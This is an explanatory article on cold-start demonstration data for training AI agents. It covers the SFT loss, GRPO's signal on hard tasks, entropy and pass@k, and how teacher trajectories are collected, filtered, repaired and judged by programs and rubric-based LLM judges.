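# Cold-start data for agent training: do curated demonstrations from strong models teach lasting habits or noisy imitation?

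## What is cold-start data, and what would count as a habit rather than a copy?

Cold-start data consists of recorded task attempts, usually by a strong AI model, that developers use to prepare another model for reinforcement learning. The second model first learns to copy the recordings. Then it makes its own attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely. The practice is common among developers of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a command line. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025), a survey of agents that search for information and write reports, describes the copying stage as a warm-up that gives an agent basic task-solving skills.

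Researchers have reported conflicting results about what a model learns from the warm-up. The student (the model in training) may learn ways of working from the teacher (the model that made the recordings), such as checking a result before moving on. Reinforcement learning can then build on these habits. Or the student may learn little more than the teacher's phrasing, mistakes and task-specific steps.

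### One recorded attempt

An agent works in a loop. It reads an observation, writes some reasoning, and takes an action. The result becomes the next observation. By step $t$, its history is $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ is what the model wrote, including its reasoning. The model acts as a policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given this history.

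*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a coding agent has to make a software project work with a new release of a library.

1. The agent runs the test suite and traces the failure to a function that the new release no longer contains.
2. It swaps in the function's apparent successor throughout the project.
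3. A targeted test passes, but the full suite exposes a new failure, which the sweeping change caused.
4. The agent undoes the change.
5. It writes a small wrapper that supports the new release and leaves the project's existing behaviour alone.
6. It runs the targeted test and the full suite again, and both pass.

A trajectory is the full record of these steps, with the reasoning and tool output in order. It becomes a demonstration when developers use it as an example for a student model to copy.

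A student could learn both the patch and the debugging strategy from this trajectory. The patch is useless in any other project, but the strategy still helps when the files and the broken function are different. Luo and colleagues describe it as reproducing the failure first, keeping edits local, testing narrowly and then broadly, and rolling back when something breaks. The trajectory also contains a mistake, the sweeping change in step 2, and a student that copies everything will learn that too.

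### What copying optimises

The copying stage goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible over all the demonstrations:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t,j} \mid h_t,\, a_{t,<j}\right)$$

Here $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of what the teacher wrote at step $t$. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student already assigns it a probability of 0.9, but 4.6 if the student assigns it 0.01, so training pushes hardest on the teacher's tokens that the student rates as unlikely.

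The sum covers only tokens that the teacher model wrote. The student reads the test suite's output in the history but isn't trained to predict it, because in real use the computer supplies it. Developers can also mask the teacher's bad steps in the same way. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes an image-editing agent whose developers collected 1,000 trajectories from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They trained the student on edits that improved the picture. Edits that made it worse stayed in the history, along with their feedback, but did not count toward the loss. In the coding example, this masking would let a student learn to undo a sweeping change without learning to make one.

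Every term in the loss is conditioned on the teacher's history, but in use the student acts on its own history, and small copying errors can compound over a long task. A low loss is therefore weak evidence of a good agent. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for details in images, found that versions of its student with a lower loss often cropped the same region repeatedly or got stuck in loops of attempted recovery. It therefore chose its starting point for reinforcement learning by running the candidates on 20 held-out prompts instead of relying on the loss. *UNIBROWSE* (2026), which trains a web-browsing agent, credits its cold start only with a stable "action grammar" and some tendency to use tools suitably. The loss did not directly penalise inefficient searching or reward recovery from a mistake.

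### Why reinforcement learning stalls on hard tasks

Reinforcement learning (RL) works on the student's own attempts. In the simplest version an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Much of the work on agents uses a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), with which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained its well-known reasoning model. The student makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a score, the advantage, that compares its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

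$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one of eight attempts passes, the mean reward is 0.125, the passing attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each failing attempt gets about −0.4. Training then makes the passing attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so GRPO assigns every attempt an advantage of zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

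How often this happens is a matter of simple probability. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $G$ fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all pass with probability $p^G$, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out. For groups of eight:

| Success rate per attempt | All eight fail | All eight pass | Group gives a signal |
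|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | about 0% | 8% |
| 8.3% | 50% | about 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 43% | about 0% | 57% |
| 18% | 20% | about 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 90% | about 0% | 43% | 57% |

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, treat a success rate below 8.3% as a warning sign, since most groups of eight attempts then contain no passes. *DRIFT* (2026) uses a stricter standard, targeting tasks with success rates between roughly 18% and 82%, where at least four in five groups contain both passes and failures.

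Making more attempts per problem has limited benefit. At a 1% success rate, all 64 attempts in a group still fail 53% of the time, and the group takes eight times the compute. If the success rate is zero, more attempts don't help at all. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls these problems the dead zone. On the hard problems in that paper, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% at least once in 16 tries.

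*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed attempts that all received an advantage of zero from GRPO, although they failed in different ways. Four ran out of their 8,192-token allowance without ever calling the code interpreter. A fifth was cut off after one failed call. The remaining three used the interpreter up to the limit of eight turns and settled on a flawed algorithm. A human tutor could have explained the difference between never using the tool and using it on a flawed plan, but that information is lost when every attempt gets the same advantage.

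This is the basic argument for a cold start. If demonstrations raise a student's success rate from 1% to only 10%, the share of groups with a signal still rises from 8% to 57%. The argument holds even if the student has learned only a few moves that happen to succeed on the training tasks. So RL making progress after a cold start, where it had stalled before, doesn't show whether the student acquired a habit or a copy.

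### Entropy and pass@k

Two further measures recur in the experiments. Entropy describes how spread out the policy's choices are:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

The sum runs over the possible next tokens (or actions), and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that picks between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 nats. One that picks the same action 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06 nats and about an 8% chance of trying the other action at least once in eight attempts. Low entropy therefore means little exploration, which matters because RL can only reward what the student tries.

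Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose two students attempt the same ten tasks. Student A always solves five of them and never solves the others, so its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. Student B solves each task 30% of the time, so its pass@1 is 30% but its pass@8 is 94%. A ranks higher on a leaderboard that reports single attempts, but B is more useful for GRPO, which learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts at the same task. A's groups all have uniform rewards and provide no signal, while nearly all of B's groups do.

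Real students can drift from B towards A as they keep copying. Aphale and Liu trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model on demonstrations for between 1 and 5.8 passes over the data. With more passes, its entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats and its pass@1 rose from 15.1% to 18.7%. After RL the order reversed, and the version that had copied least reached the highest pass@10. A second model, with 6.7 billion parameters, started with far higher success rates and showed no reversal. Both models wrote programs in a single reply, so the result applies to multi-step agents only by analogy.

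### From AlphaGo to DeepSeek-R1

Copying experts before reinforcement learning is older than language-model agents. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo.

DeepSeek tried the two options in the opposite order. It first applied GRPO to its 671-billion-parameter base model, with no demonstrations, and called the result R1-Zero. On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1-Zero learned to check its own steps and try alternative approaches without being shown how, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

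For the next model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added a cold start of a few thousand examples. It sampled several solutions per problem from R1-Zero, kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, and used another of its models to clean up the language. Human annotators supplied the pattern for the conversational style and checked the output. The original text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the cold start was meant to avoid an unstable early phase of RL, make the output more readable and improve performance. The revised version instead calls the motive primarily "product-driven" and says users prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking.

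The stage-by-stage scores in the revised version are instructive:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Instruction following (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (direct RL) | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| After the cold start | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| After the RL that followed | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Final R1, after a further round of SFT and RL | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The gain in following instructions came with the cold start and persisted through RL. In competition mathematics, the cold-started model was still behind R1-Zero after its first round of RL. DeepSeek attributes the initial drop in performance to the small cold-start dataset. The comparison is confounded because R1's training also rewarded sticking to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy in DeepSeek's own tests. R1 made the cold start familiar, but because it used no tools, its results could not establish what demonstrations do for an agent that has to act,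 read the result and change course.

### Two readings, and how to tell them apart

A cold start may give the student a behavioural prior, meaning tendencies to plan, use tools, check its work and recover from errors, which steer what it explores during RL. Or it may produce noisy imitation, where the student copies the teacher's errors, style or task-specific moves without learning a skill that carries over to other tasks. These two readings lead to different predictions.

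| | Lasting prior | Noisy imitation |
|---|---|---|
| After RL | The demonstrated way of working persists, and the agent beats one trained by direct RL (no cold start) | The early gain fades, or the agent ends up worse |
| On unseen tasks | The gain carries over | The gain stays with familiar tasks |
| When the demonstrations change | How the teacher works matters more than whether each answer was right | The teacher's errors and stock phrases turn up in the student |

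A score taken straight after the cold start measures almost none of this. A proper comparison needs two runs with the same student and the same RL, one with demonstrations and one without. It also needs held-out tasks and a count of how often the behaviour occurs before and after.

In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) come close to that design. They gave copies of a 4-billion-parameter model different cold starts for solving competition mathematics with a code interpreter, then trained each copy with RL. The students' tool use during RL stayed close to the pattern in their demonstrations, as the prior reading predicts. But a habit can last without being a good one. Two of the cold starts consisted mostly of trajectories with one or two tool calls, and the students that began from them ended up no better than a student with no cold start.

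The same work offers evidence on whether the way of working matters more than the answer. Every demonstration in the researchers' own collection ended in a correct answer, with no failed tool calls. Yet the 4,000 trajectories with at least nine tool calls made a better starting point than the 22,000 with at most one. Correctness cannot explain this difference, but difficulty might, because problems that take nine calls are probably harder. The researchers do not report checking for that within the collection. *T²PO* (2026) cites earlier work by Cai and colleagues, which similarly found that RL benefits more from search behaviour in the demonstrations, especially backtracking, than from memorised correct solutions.

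There is also evidence for imitation. The *HaPRL* developers removed trajectories full of recovery phrases and repeated sentences from their cold-start data, because these patterns persisted after the imitation stage and led to endless loops. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained three small students on the trajectories of a 31-billion-parameter teacher in WebShop, a simulated online store. The teacher bought a fully suitable item 53% of the time. The students did so between 24% and 43% of the time before training, but only between 15% and 19% afterwards. They kept searching until they ran out of turns instead of buying. The teacher did not make this error. The students had copied its searching, the most visible part of its behaviour, without learning its judgement of when to stop.

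A more modest possibility is that a cold start mostly teaches the interface. The search agent in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reached about the same final accuracy with a cold start as without one. However, direct RL occasionally collapsed into garbled tool calls that the system could not execute, which never happened in the cold-started runs. Knowing how to write a valid call is a lasting benefit, but a much smaller one than knowing how to investigate.

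Both readings can apply to a single dataset. Zeng and colleagues also used their teacher's trajectories on τ²-bench, where an agent handles airline and retail customers under a written policy. After copying them, a 4-billion-parameter student rose from 47.8% to 53.3% on held-out tasks, so some of what it learned carried over to new tasks. After a further 300 steps of GRPO, the student with the cold start earned more reward on the training tasks than one without it, but did no better on held-out tasks. The researchers hypothesize that copying had also instilled patterns specific to the training tasks, and that RL amplified those. This was only one student on one benchmark, but in this case the demonstrations improved performance on unseen tasks before RL and gave no advantage on them afterwards.

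## How is a cold-start dataset collected and cleaned?

To build a cold-start dataset, developers usually choose tasks, run a teacher model on them, keep the attempts that pass a check, repair or drop malformed ones, and balance lengths and subjects. They then train the student on what is left. Each step removes noise but also changes which tasks and ways of working the student sees, and some of those changes are unintended.

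### Choosing the tasks

A task is worth demonstrating if its result can be checked and the student cannot already do it. *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple rule for the second condition. The rule selected training tasks for iCoder-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes hardware designs and code for graphics processors. Before training, the student and its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each attempted every task four times. A task entered the cold-start data only if the student failed all four times and the teacher passed at least once. The dataset kept one passing trajectory per task. An AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, chose these details within procedures that people had written.

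The rule uses demonstrations for the tasks where GRPO learns least, since a group of attempts that all fail gives no training signal. But four attempts give only a rough measure of ability. A student that solves a task 20% of the time still fails four in a row 41% of the time, so the rule selects some tasks that the student can already solve occasionally. A teacher that solves a task 5% of the time has only a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, so the rule drops most of the tasks that are hardest for the teacher, because they have no successful attempt to copy. On the second level of KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, the student's share of correct programs rose from 28% to 53% after the cold start, but that gain reflects the whole cold start, not just the selection rule.

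MiroMind, which develops web research agents, divides tasks differently. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), it uses questions that weaker agents can solve for SFT and saves those that stronger agents struggle with for RL. This gives the student cleaner examples to copy but may leave RL with questions the student never gets right. In the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a search agent from Alibaba, the developers guard against this by running the student several times on each problem after the cold start and dropping the problems it always or never solves.

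Training search agents often requires writing new questions. In *WebSailor*, Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) start from a rare entity, follow links at random to build a graph of related facts, and turn part of the graph into a question. They then make the details vaguer, for example by replacing an exact date with "in the early 2010s". With browsing tools, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 47% of these questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 39%. The same models scored 90% and 84% on the training questions for WebDancer, an earlier agent.

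Some of that difficulty comes from blurred clues that can fit more than one answer. The answer key may also contain mistakes. One of the paper's two sample questions asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital, and the listed answer is the Rue de Rivoli, a street in Paris.

### Running the teacher

The teacher works through the tasks in an environment that responds to its actions. WebSailor used the live web, with a search tool, a page-reading tool and a limit of 30 tool calls. Live tools are realistic, but they cost money, change over time and sometimes fail. Alibaba's team therefore also uses a simulated web, built from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, and a "prior world" in which the model writes out its actions without receiving real responses. These cheaper environments supply most of the data for mid-training, a stage before the cold start that exposes the model to large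 amounts of agent behaviour.

Later rounds of data collection don't need a separate teacher model. Alibaba's team uses its RL-improved policy to curate better training data for the next round, much as DeepSeek drew R1's cold-start data from R1-Zero.

SFT needs only the teacher's text, so a closed model is technically as suitable as an open one. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains an agent to run statistical tests, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) used Astra Medium, a closed model that can read images, to write programs that control a simulated robot.

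OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models. Whether a small, specialised research agent competes with a general-purpose assistant is open to interpretation. Some open-weight models have much freer terms. For example, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allows others to train models on its output. WebSailor, Tongyi DeepResearch and iCoder-27B all took their demonstrations from open models.

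### Keeping the attempts that succeed

The most common filter is rejection sampling, which means generating many trajectories and keeping only those that pass a check. The share that passes varies widely. In *EmbodyAgent*, the teacher made 1,620 attempts, and an average of 32% per task passed. *ContextPilot* (2026), which trains an agent to manage its own memory while reading long texts, allowed two retries after a wrong answer and obtained correct trajectories for 3,114 of 3,196 questions (97%). Retries help most with harder questions. For example, a teacher that is right 30% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

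*CLI-Universe* (2026) directly tests the filter on command-line tasks. One copy of a 32-billion-parameter student learned from all 10,000 trajectories, and another from only the 6,000 that passed every test. The copy trained on the filtered set scored 33.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, against 28.2% for the copy trained on everything. In this test, removing the failures improved the score despite leaving 40% less data, at least when measured straight after SFT.

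An outcome check can still discard good attempts and keep bad ones. If a question has two valid answers and the key lists only one, the check discards attempts that reached the other. If the key is wrong, it keeps only the attempts that reached the same wrong answer. It also discards a careful investigation with a mistake in the last step, but keeps a lucky guess. Ma, Chen and colleagues point out in *From Patches to Trajectories* that a student model also copies the flaws in successful attempts, including unsupported leaps and redundant loops. Some developers therefore score the process as well as the result. In *ContextPilot*, a language model checked for poor memory management, but that check and a length limit together removed only 46 more trajectories.

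A correct answer is also worthless as a demonstration if the teacher could see the answer key. *Fisher-R1* removed leaked answers and information meant only for the teacher from both the prompts and the text the student would learn to copy. It also required each trajectory to have a valid multi-turn record and a conclusion that a program could read. Of 4,611 trajectories, 3,851 (83.5%) remained.

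### Repairing malformed attempts

Even strong models produce messy trajectories. For the first version of its agent, described in *MiroThinker* (2025), MiroMind collected trajectories from several leading models, including GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1. The raw trajectories often repeated the same text within a response or across several. They also contained calls with wrong tool names or broken arguments. The developers filtered out some of these trajectories and repaired others. The data for version 1.7 had the same problems, along with calls to tools that did not exist and failures to retry after an error. This time the developers cleaned the data with fixed rules.

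Fixed rules can catch malformed tool calls, because a program can compare a tool's name with the list of available tools or check whether the arguments parse. But the choice of remedy affects what the student learns. If a teacher model misspells an argument, receives an error message and corrects the call on the next step, dropping the trajectory loses a successful attempt. Correcting the first call saves the attempt but deletes the recovery. Masking the bad call in the loss keeps both the successful attempt and the recovery in the training data.

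MiroThinker-1.7's software corrects many malformed tool calls before running them. This makes long tasks more reliable, but it leaves the agent with fewer errors to recover from. Recordings made with such software will therefore contain fewer recoveries for a student model to copy.

Li and colleagues went further and replaced the teacher's reasoning altogether. They considered the reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 too wordy for tasks with dozens of tool calls, and feared that copying its style would discourage the student from exploring in its own way. So they kept only the actions and tool results of each successful attempt and had a second model write a short justification for every step:

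$$\hat{\tau}_t \sim \pi^*(\tau \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1}, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $\hat{\tau}_t$ is the new reasoning at step $t$, $\pi^*$ is the second model, $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ is the history with the earlier reasoning already rewritten, $a_t$ is the teacher's action and $o_t$ is its result. The teacher chose $a_t$ before $o_t$ was available, but the second model is given both. The new reasoning can therefore sound more certain than the evidence at the time justified, and a student that copies it may learn to draw conclusions before it has enough evidence.

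### Lengths and subjects

WebSailor keeps a trajectory only if it ends in a correct answer, stays within 32,000 tokens and contains more than five tool calls. The length limit reflects how much text the student can handle, and the minimum number of calls removes questions that need little planning. The cold-start dataset contained just over 2,000 examples.

The last two filters conflict. A trajectory with six calls can use about 5,300 tokens per call, including the tool's output, while one with 30 calls can use only about 1,070. Long investigations therefore pass only if their calls and outputs are short. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the token limit may hold the agent back on harder problems, and many of the agent's failures came from running out of context.

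Tongyi DeepResearch keeps more of the long trajectories by training in two stages. The first stage uses ordinary trajectories shorter than 40,000 tokens, along with examples, also under that limit, in which the agent works from a running summary instead of its full history. The second stage raises the limit to 128,000 tokens and adds the longer trajectories, with a few shorter ones for stability. For iCoder-27B, examples over the limit were dropped, never truncated. A truncated demonstration would end mid-task, without the final answer that made it worth keeping.

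Length also affects how much each demonstration counts. *Fisher-R1* adds up the losses on all the demonstrations and divides by the total number of tokens that the student has to copy:

$$\bar{L}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i L_i(\theta)}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on demonstration $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of its tokens that count toward the loss. Every counted token has equal weight, so one demonstration with 10,000 counted tokens influences training as much as ten demonstrations with 1,000 each.

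A cap per task keeps easy or plentiful tasks from dominating the dataset. *EmbodyAgent* kept ten episodes for each of its ten robot tasks, although some must have been much easier for the teacher than others. The 100 episodes contained 1,475 separate responses to imitate.

### An imagined batch of 10,000 attempts

This example uses invented numbers to show how the filters combine. A developer has 2,500 search questions and runs the teacher four times on each. The teacher is right 90% of the time on 1,000 easy questions, 40% of the time on 1,000 medium ones and 5% of the time on 500 hard ones. The developer then applies WebSailor's three filters, a format check, and iCoder's limit of one trajectory per task.

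| Attempts remaining | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct answer | 3,600 | 1,600 | 100 | 5,300 |
| Well-formed (90% of each group) | 3,240 | 1,440 | 90 | 4,770 |
| Within 32,000 tokens (100%, 75%, 40%) | 3,240 | 1,080 | 36 | 4,356 |
| More than five tool calls (20%, 80%, 100%) | 648 | 864 | 36 | 1,548 |
| One per question | 507 | 622 | 35 | 1,164 |

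Hard questions fall from 20% of the pool to 3% of the finished dataset, and 465 of the 500 are missing from it entirely. The answer check causes most of this loss, and the length limit then removes more than half of the hard attempts that remain. The minimum number of tool calls and the limit of one trajectory per question raise the share of hard questions, since they remove mostly easy and medium attempts. The format check discards 530 attempts with correct answers, including any in which the teacher made a malformed call and recovered from it.

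Running the teacher more often on hard questions would help, but in this example it would take nearly 40 attempts to have a 50% chance of getting a usable demonstration for a hard question.

### Which steps matter most

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, tested the steps one at a time. For nearly every comparison, they collected 10,000 trajectories per option and trained an 8-billion-parameter student model on each set. They measured each student's average score on three tests of software repair and command-line work.

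| Step | Options compared | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task source | 95 sources | 2.0% | 18.8% |
| Mixing sources | The best 1 to 32 | 15.0% (32 sources) | 18.2% (4 sources) |
| Rewriting tasks | Six methods, or none | 12.3% (made harder) | 15.6% (unchanged) |
| Filtering tasks | Four methods, or random choice | 14.1% (random) | 17.4% (longest GPT-5 answers) |
| Teacher | Five models | 11.9% | 18.6% |
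| Filtering trajectories | At least five turns, or random choice | 14.5% (random) | 18.0% (at least five turns) |

The source of the tasks made by far the largest difference, though some of this probably reflects how closely the training tasks resembled the tests. Demonstrations from SWE-smith, a collection of software bugs, produced the best score on software repair, 32.3%, but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench. Demonstrations based on questions from a computer help forum produced 13.3% on software repair and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench. These results suggest that the student model learned techniques for particular kinds of task more than a general way of working.

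The comparison of trajectory filters is the best controlled. Longer trajectories contain more text, so Raoof and colleagues trained both student models on about 145 million tokens each. The model trained on 9,859 trajectories with at least five turns scored 3.5 points higher than the one trained on 14,470 random trajectories.

The task filter is harder to interpret. Choosing tasks on which GPT-5 wrote long answers beat random choice by 3.3 points, which suggests that difficult tasks make better demonstrations. But choosing tasks with the shortest answers also beat random choice, by 1.9 points. That smaller gain may be noise, but if it is real, something besides difficulty must also contribute.

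Rewriting tasks did not help at 10,000 trajectories but did at larger scale. Running the teacher more often on the same tasks stopped improving the student between about 32,000 and 100,000 trajectories. The developers then turned the 997 tasks in their smallest source into more than 21,000 variants. With these variants, increasing the dataset from 32,000 to 100,000 trajectories raised a 32-billion-parameter student's score by 7.7 points on software repair and 5.0 points on Terminal-Bench.

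All these scores were measured right after SFT, and the same researchers found that a good source of demonstrations can be a poor source of tasks for RL. After a cold start on SWE-smith, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 15.1%. The researchers then tried eight task sources for RL. More SWE-smith tasks did not change the average, while a collection of short programming puzzles, which had ranked 85th of 95 as a source of demonstrations, raised it to 21.7%.

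## How are the reasoning and the actions in a demonstration judged?

An answer check can let through many lucky guesses and discard many sound attempts. On a question with four options, a teacher that guesses blindly is right 25% of the time, and if the developer allows four attempts, at least one guess passes 68% of the time. A teacher that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error only 67% of the time. If one error is enough to fail, the check discards a third of the attempts, although nearly every step in them is worth copying.

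Developers therefore also judge what happens during an attempt. Some checks are programs, and others use a language model to assess the steps, the reasoning or the argument for the final answer.

### Testing actions with a program

In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) automatically generate programs that check the work of an agent operating a desktop computer. A language model writes a task along with code that inspects the computer's final state, such as the contents of a saved spreadsheet. The model runs the code in an isolated test environment and revises it until it works. A reference agent then attempts the task, and the developers compare its pass rates according to the program and a separate reward model. Where the two rates differ widely, people check some of the tasks by hand.

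Code of this kind doesn't check how the agent reached the result. An agent that deletes the wrong file, restores it and then finishes the job passes just like one that went straight to the goal. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) addresses this with an LLM judge that labels, for each step, which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the agent made progress on it.

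Programs can also test a single action if they have something to compare it with. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, apply two tests to public recordings of phone and website use. Roughly 20% of AndroidControl, one of the main collections, has the wrong action type or click position. In the first test, an 8-billion-parameter model predicts the next action ten times from the same screen and history, and the researchers drop the step if fewer than three predictions match the recording. In the second, a 32-billion-parameter model reads a description of the intended button or field and draws a box around it on the screenshot. The researchers keep the step only if the recorded click falls inside the box.

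The prediction test removes noise, but it also removes some of the good steps that a student has most to learn from. If the smaller model finds the right action at a step only 20% of the time, the test drops that step 68% of the time. The selection rule for iCoder-27B did the opposite, keeping only tasks that the student had failed.

A mismatch with the recording is weak evidence of a mistake anyway, because several actions are often right. A user can reach a setting through a menu or by searching for it. Yang, Wu and colleagues call this problem partial verifiability. Let $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ be the set of actions that would advance the task from state $s$, and let $\tilde{a}(s)$ be the recorded action, assumed to be one of them. A check against the recording gives the score

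$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \tilde{a}(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An action that scores 1 is guaranteed to be in $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$, but an action that scores 0 may be either a mistake or a valid alternative.

### Scoring a step against a rubric

An LLM judge can accept a valid alternative, because it works from a description of good behaviour instead of one recorded action. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Challenges*, set out a rubric for single steps by a phone agent. The judge receives the task, the action, the agent's reasoning, and screenshots from before and after. It considers two things:

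- **Grounding:** whether the reasoning correctly describes and justifies the action.
- **Goal alignment:** whether the action plausibly advances the task. Necessary navigation counts as progress.

The judge combines them into one whole number from 1 to 10, which should be close to the weaker of the two. When uncertain, it chooses the lower score. A score of 8 or 9 means the step is reliable with minor flaws, 6 or 7 means it is usable, and 3 or below means it is wrong or misleading.

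In an invented example, an agent is asked to set an alarm for 7:00 on weekdays. The screen shows an alarm set to 7:00, with no days selected. The agent writes "The time is right, so I'll save the alarm" and taps Save. The reasoning matches the action, but the alarm will ring only once. The table compares this step with two variants.

| Reasoning | Action | Grounding | Goal alignment | Average | Overall score |
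|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The time is right, so I'll save | Taps Save | 9 | 3 | 6 | About 3 |
| No days are selected, so I'll add Monday | Taps Monday | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The time is right, so I'll save | Taps Monday | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | About 2 |

Averaging the reasoning and action scores would make the first step look usable, but a student that copied it would learn to stop too early with a confident explanation. In the last row, the action is right, but a student would learn to write one thing and do another. Keeping the overall score near the weaker dimension gives both steps a low score.

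This rubric applies to one step at a time, so it can't detect when an agent keeps repeating the same steps. Kang and colleagues have a separate rubric for whole trajectories, which scores whether the agent achieved the goal and how efficiently. Dropping every low-scoring step would also spoil examples of recovery from mistakes, as correcting malformed tool calls does.

The researchers used their rubrics to compare datasets, not to filter one. They scored 500 trajectories from their own generation method, MobileGen, and 500 from each of two earlier methods. They also trained three student models on each kind of data and tested them on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in Android apps.

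| Training data | Step score | Trajectory score | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.3% |
| OS-Genesis | 6.73 | 5.84 | 31.9% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| GUI-ReWalk | 7.39 | 7.10 | 33.6% | 41.4% | 31.9% |
| MobileGen | 8.13–8.37 | 8.19–8.44 | 40.5% | 45.7% | 42.2% |

Data with higher scores produced better students, except that the 14-billion-parameter student did worse when trained on GUI-ReWalk data than on OS-Genesis data. But MobileGen also matches the difficulty of its tasks to each student, which could explain its lead even if its steps are no better. Some MobileGen trajectories contain redundant detours, which lower their scores on the trajectory rubric. The researchers suggest that these detours may even help the student by showing it more varied behaviour.

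### Matching the reasoning to the action

Most public recordings of phone and web use contain little or no reasoning. Yang, Wu and colleagues had a language model write reasoning for every step, with the recorded action as a reference. They tried GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and the quality of the reasoning differed substantially. The instructions also mattered. Earlier researchers had asked for a brief thought, whereas this team asked for a description of the screen, a reflection on progress and a plan. The finished dataset averages 210 tokens of reasoning per step, compared with 85 or fewer in the earlier web and mobile collections they examined.

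The writer could choose a different action if it had a good reason, but the click position always came from the original recording. A step could therefore pair reasoning for pressing "Reply" with a click on "Forward". The box test catches this mismatch because the box surrounds the element the writer named. It cannot check steps without a click position, such as a decision that the task is finished.

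Filtering reduced the data from about 170,000 steps to 81,000. It raised a 3-billion-parameter student's scores after SFT on AndroidControl's high-level tasks by 4.5 points for pass@1 and 6.3 points for pass@4. The researchers applied the prediction test and the box test together, so the gain may come from removing mismatched reasoning or simply from removing wrong clicks.

### Linking the evidence to the conclusion

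Even if every action fits its reasoning, the final conclusion may not follow from what the agent found. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Given to Gathered Evidence*, screen demonstrations for this problem when training an 8-billion-parameter medical agent. The agent answers multiple-choice questions about a patient's diagnoses by choosing which scans, measurements and reports to look at. Its teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, produced 147,434 trajectories without seeing the correct answers. Each was meant to end with a short "insight" connecting the findings to the answer.

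A second model, Kimi K2.6, scores the insight on four criteria:

$$s = 0.3\,e + 0.3\,l + 0.2\,a + 0.2\,c$$

Here $e$ stands for identifying specific evidence, $l$ for logical reasoning, $a$ for how well the insight supports the chosen answer, and $c$ for completeness, each scored from 0 to 1. The filter keeps a trajectory if it contains at least one tool call and $s$ is 0.4 or more, even if the answer is wrong.

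In one of the paper's sample trajectories, the agent compares liver scans taken about two years apart, finds that a lesion has not grown, and concludes that it is benign, even though a draft report calls for further investigation. This kind of argument should score well. But the judge reads only text, so the argument would look just as good if the agent had misread the scans and the lesion had doubled in size.

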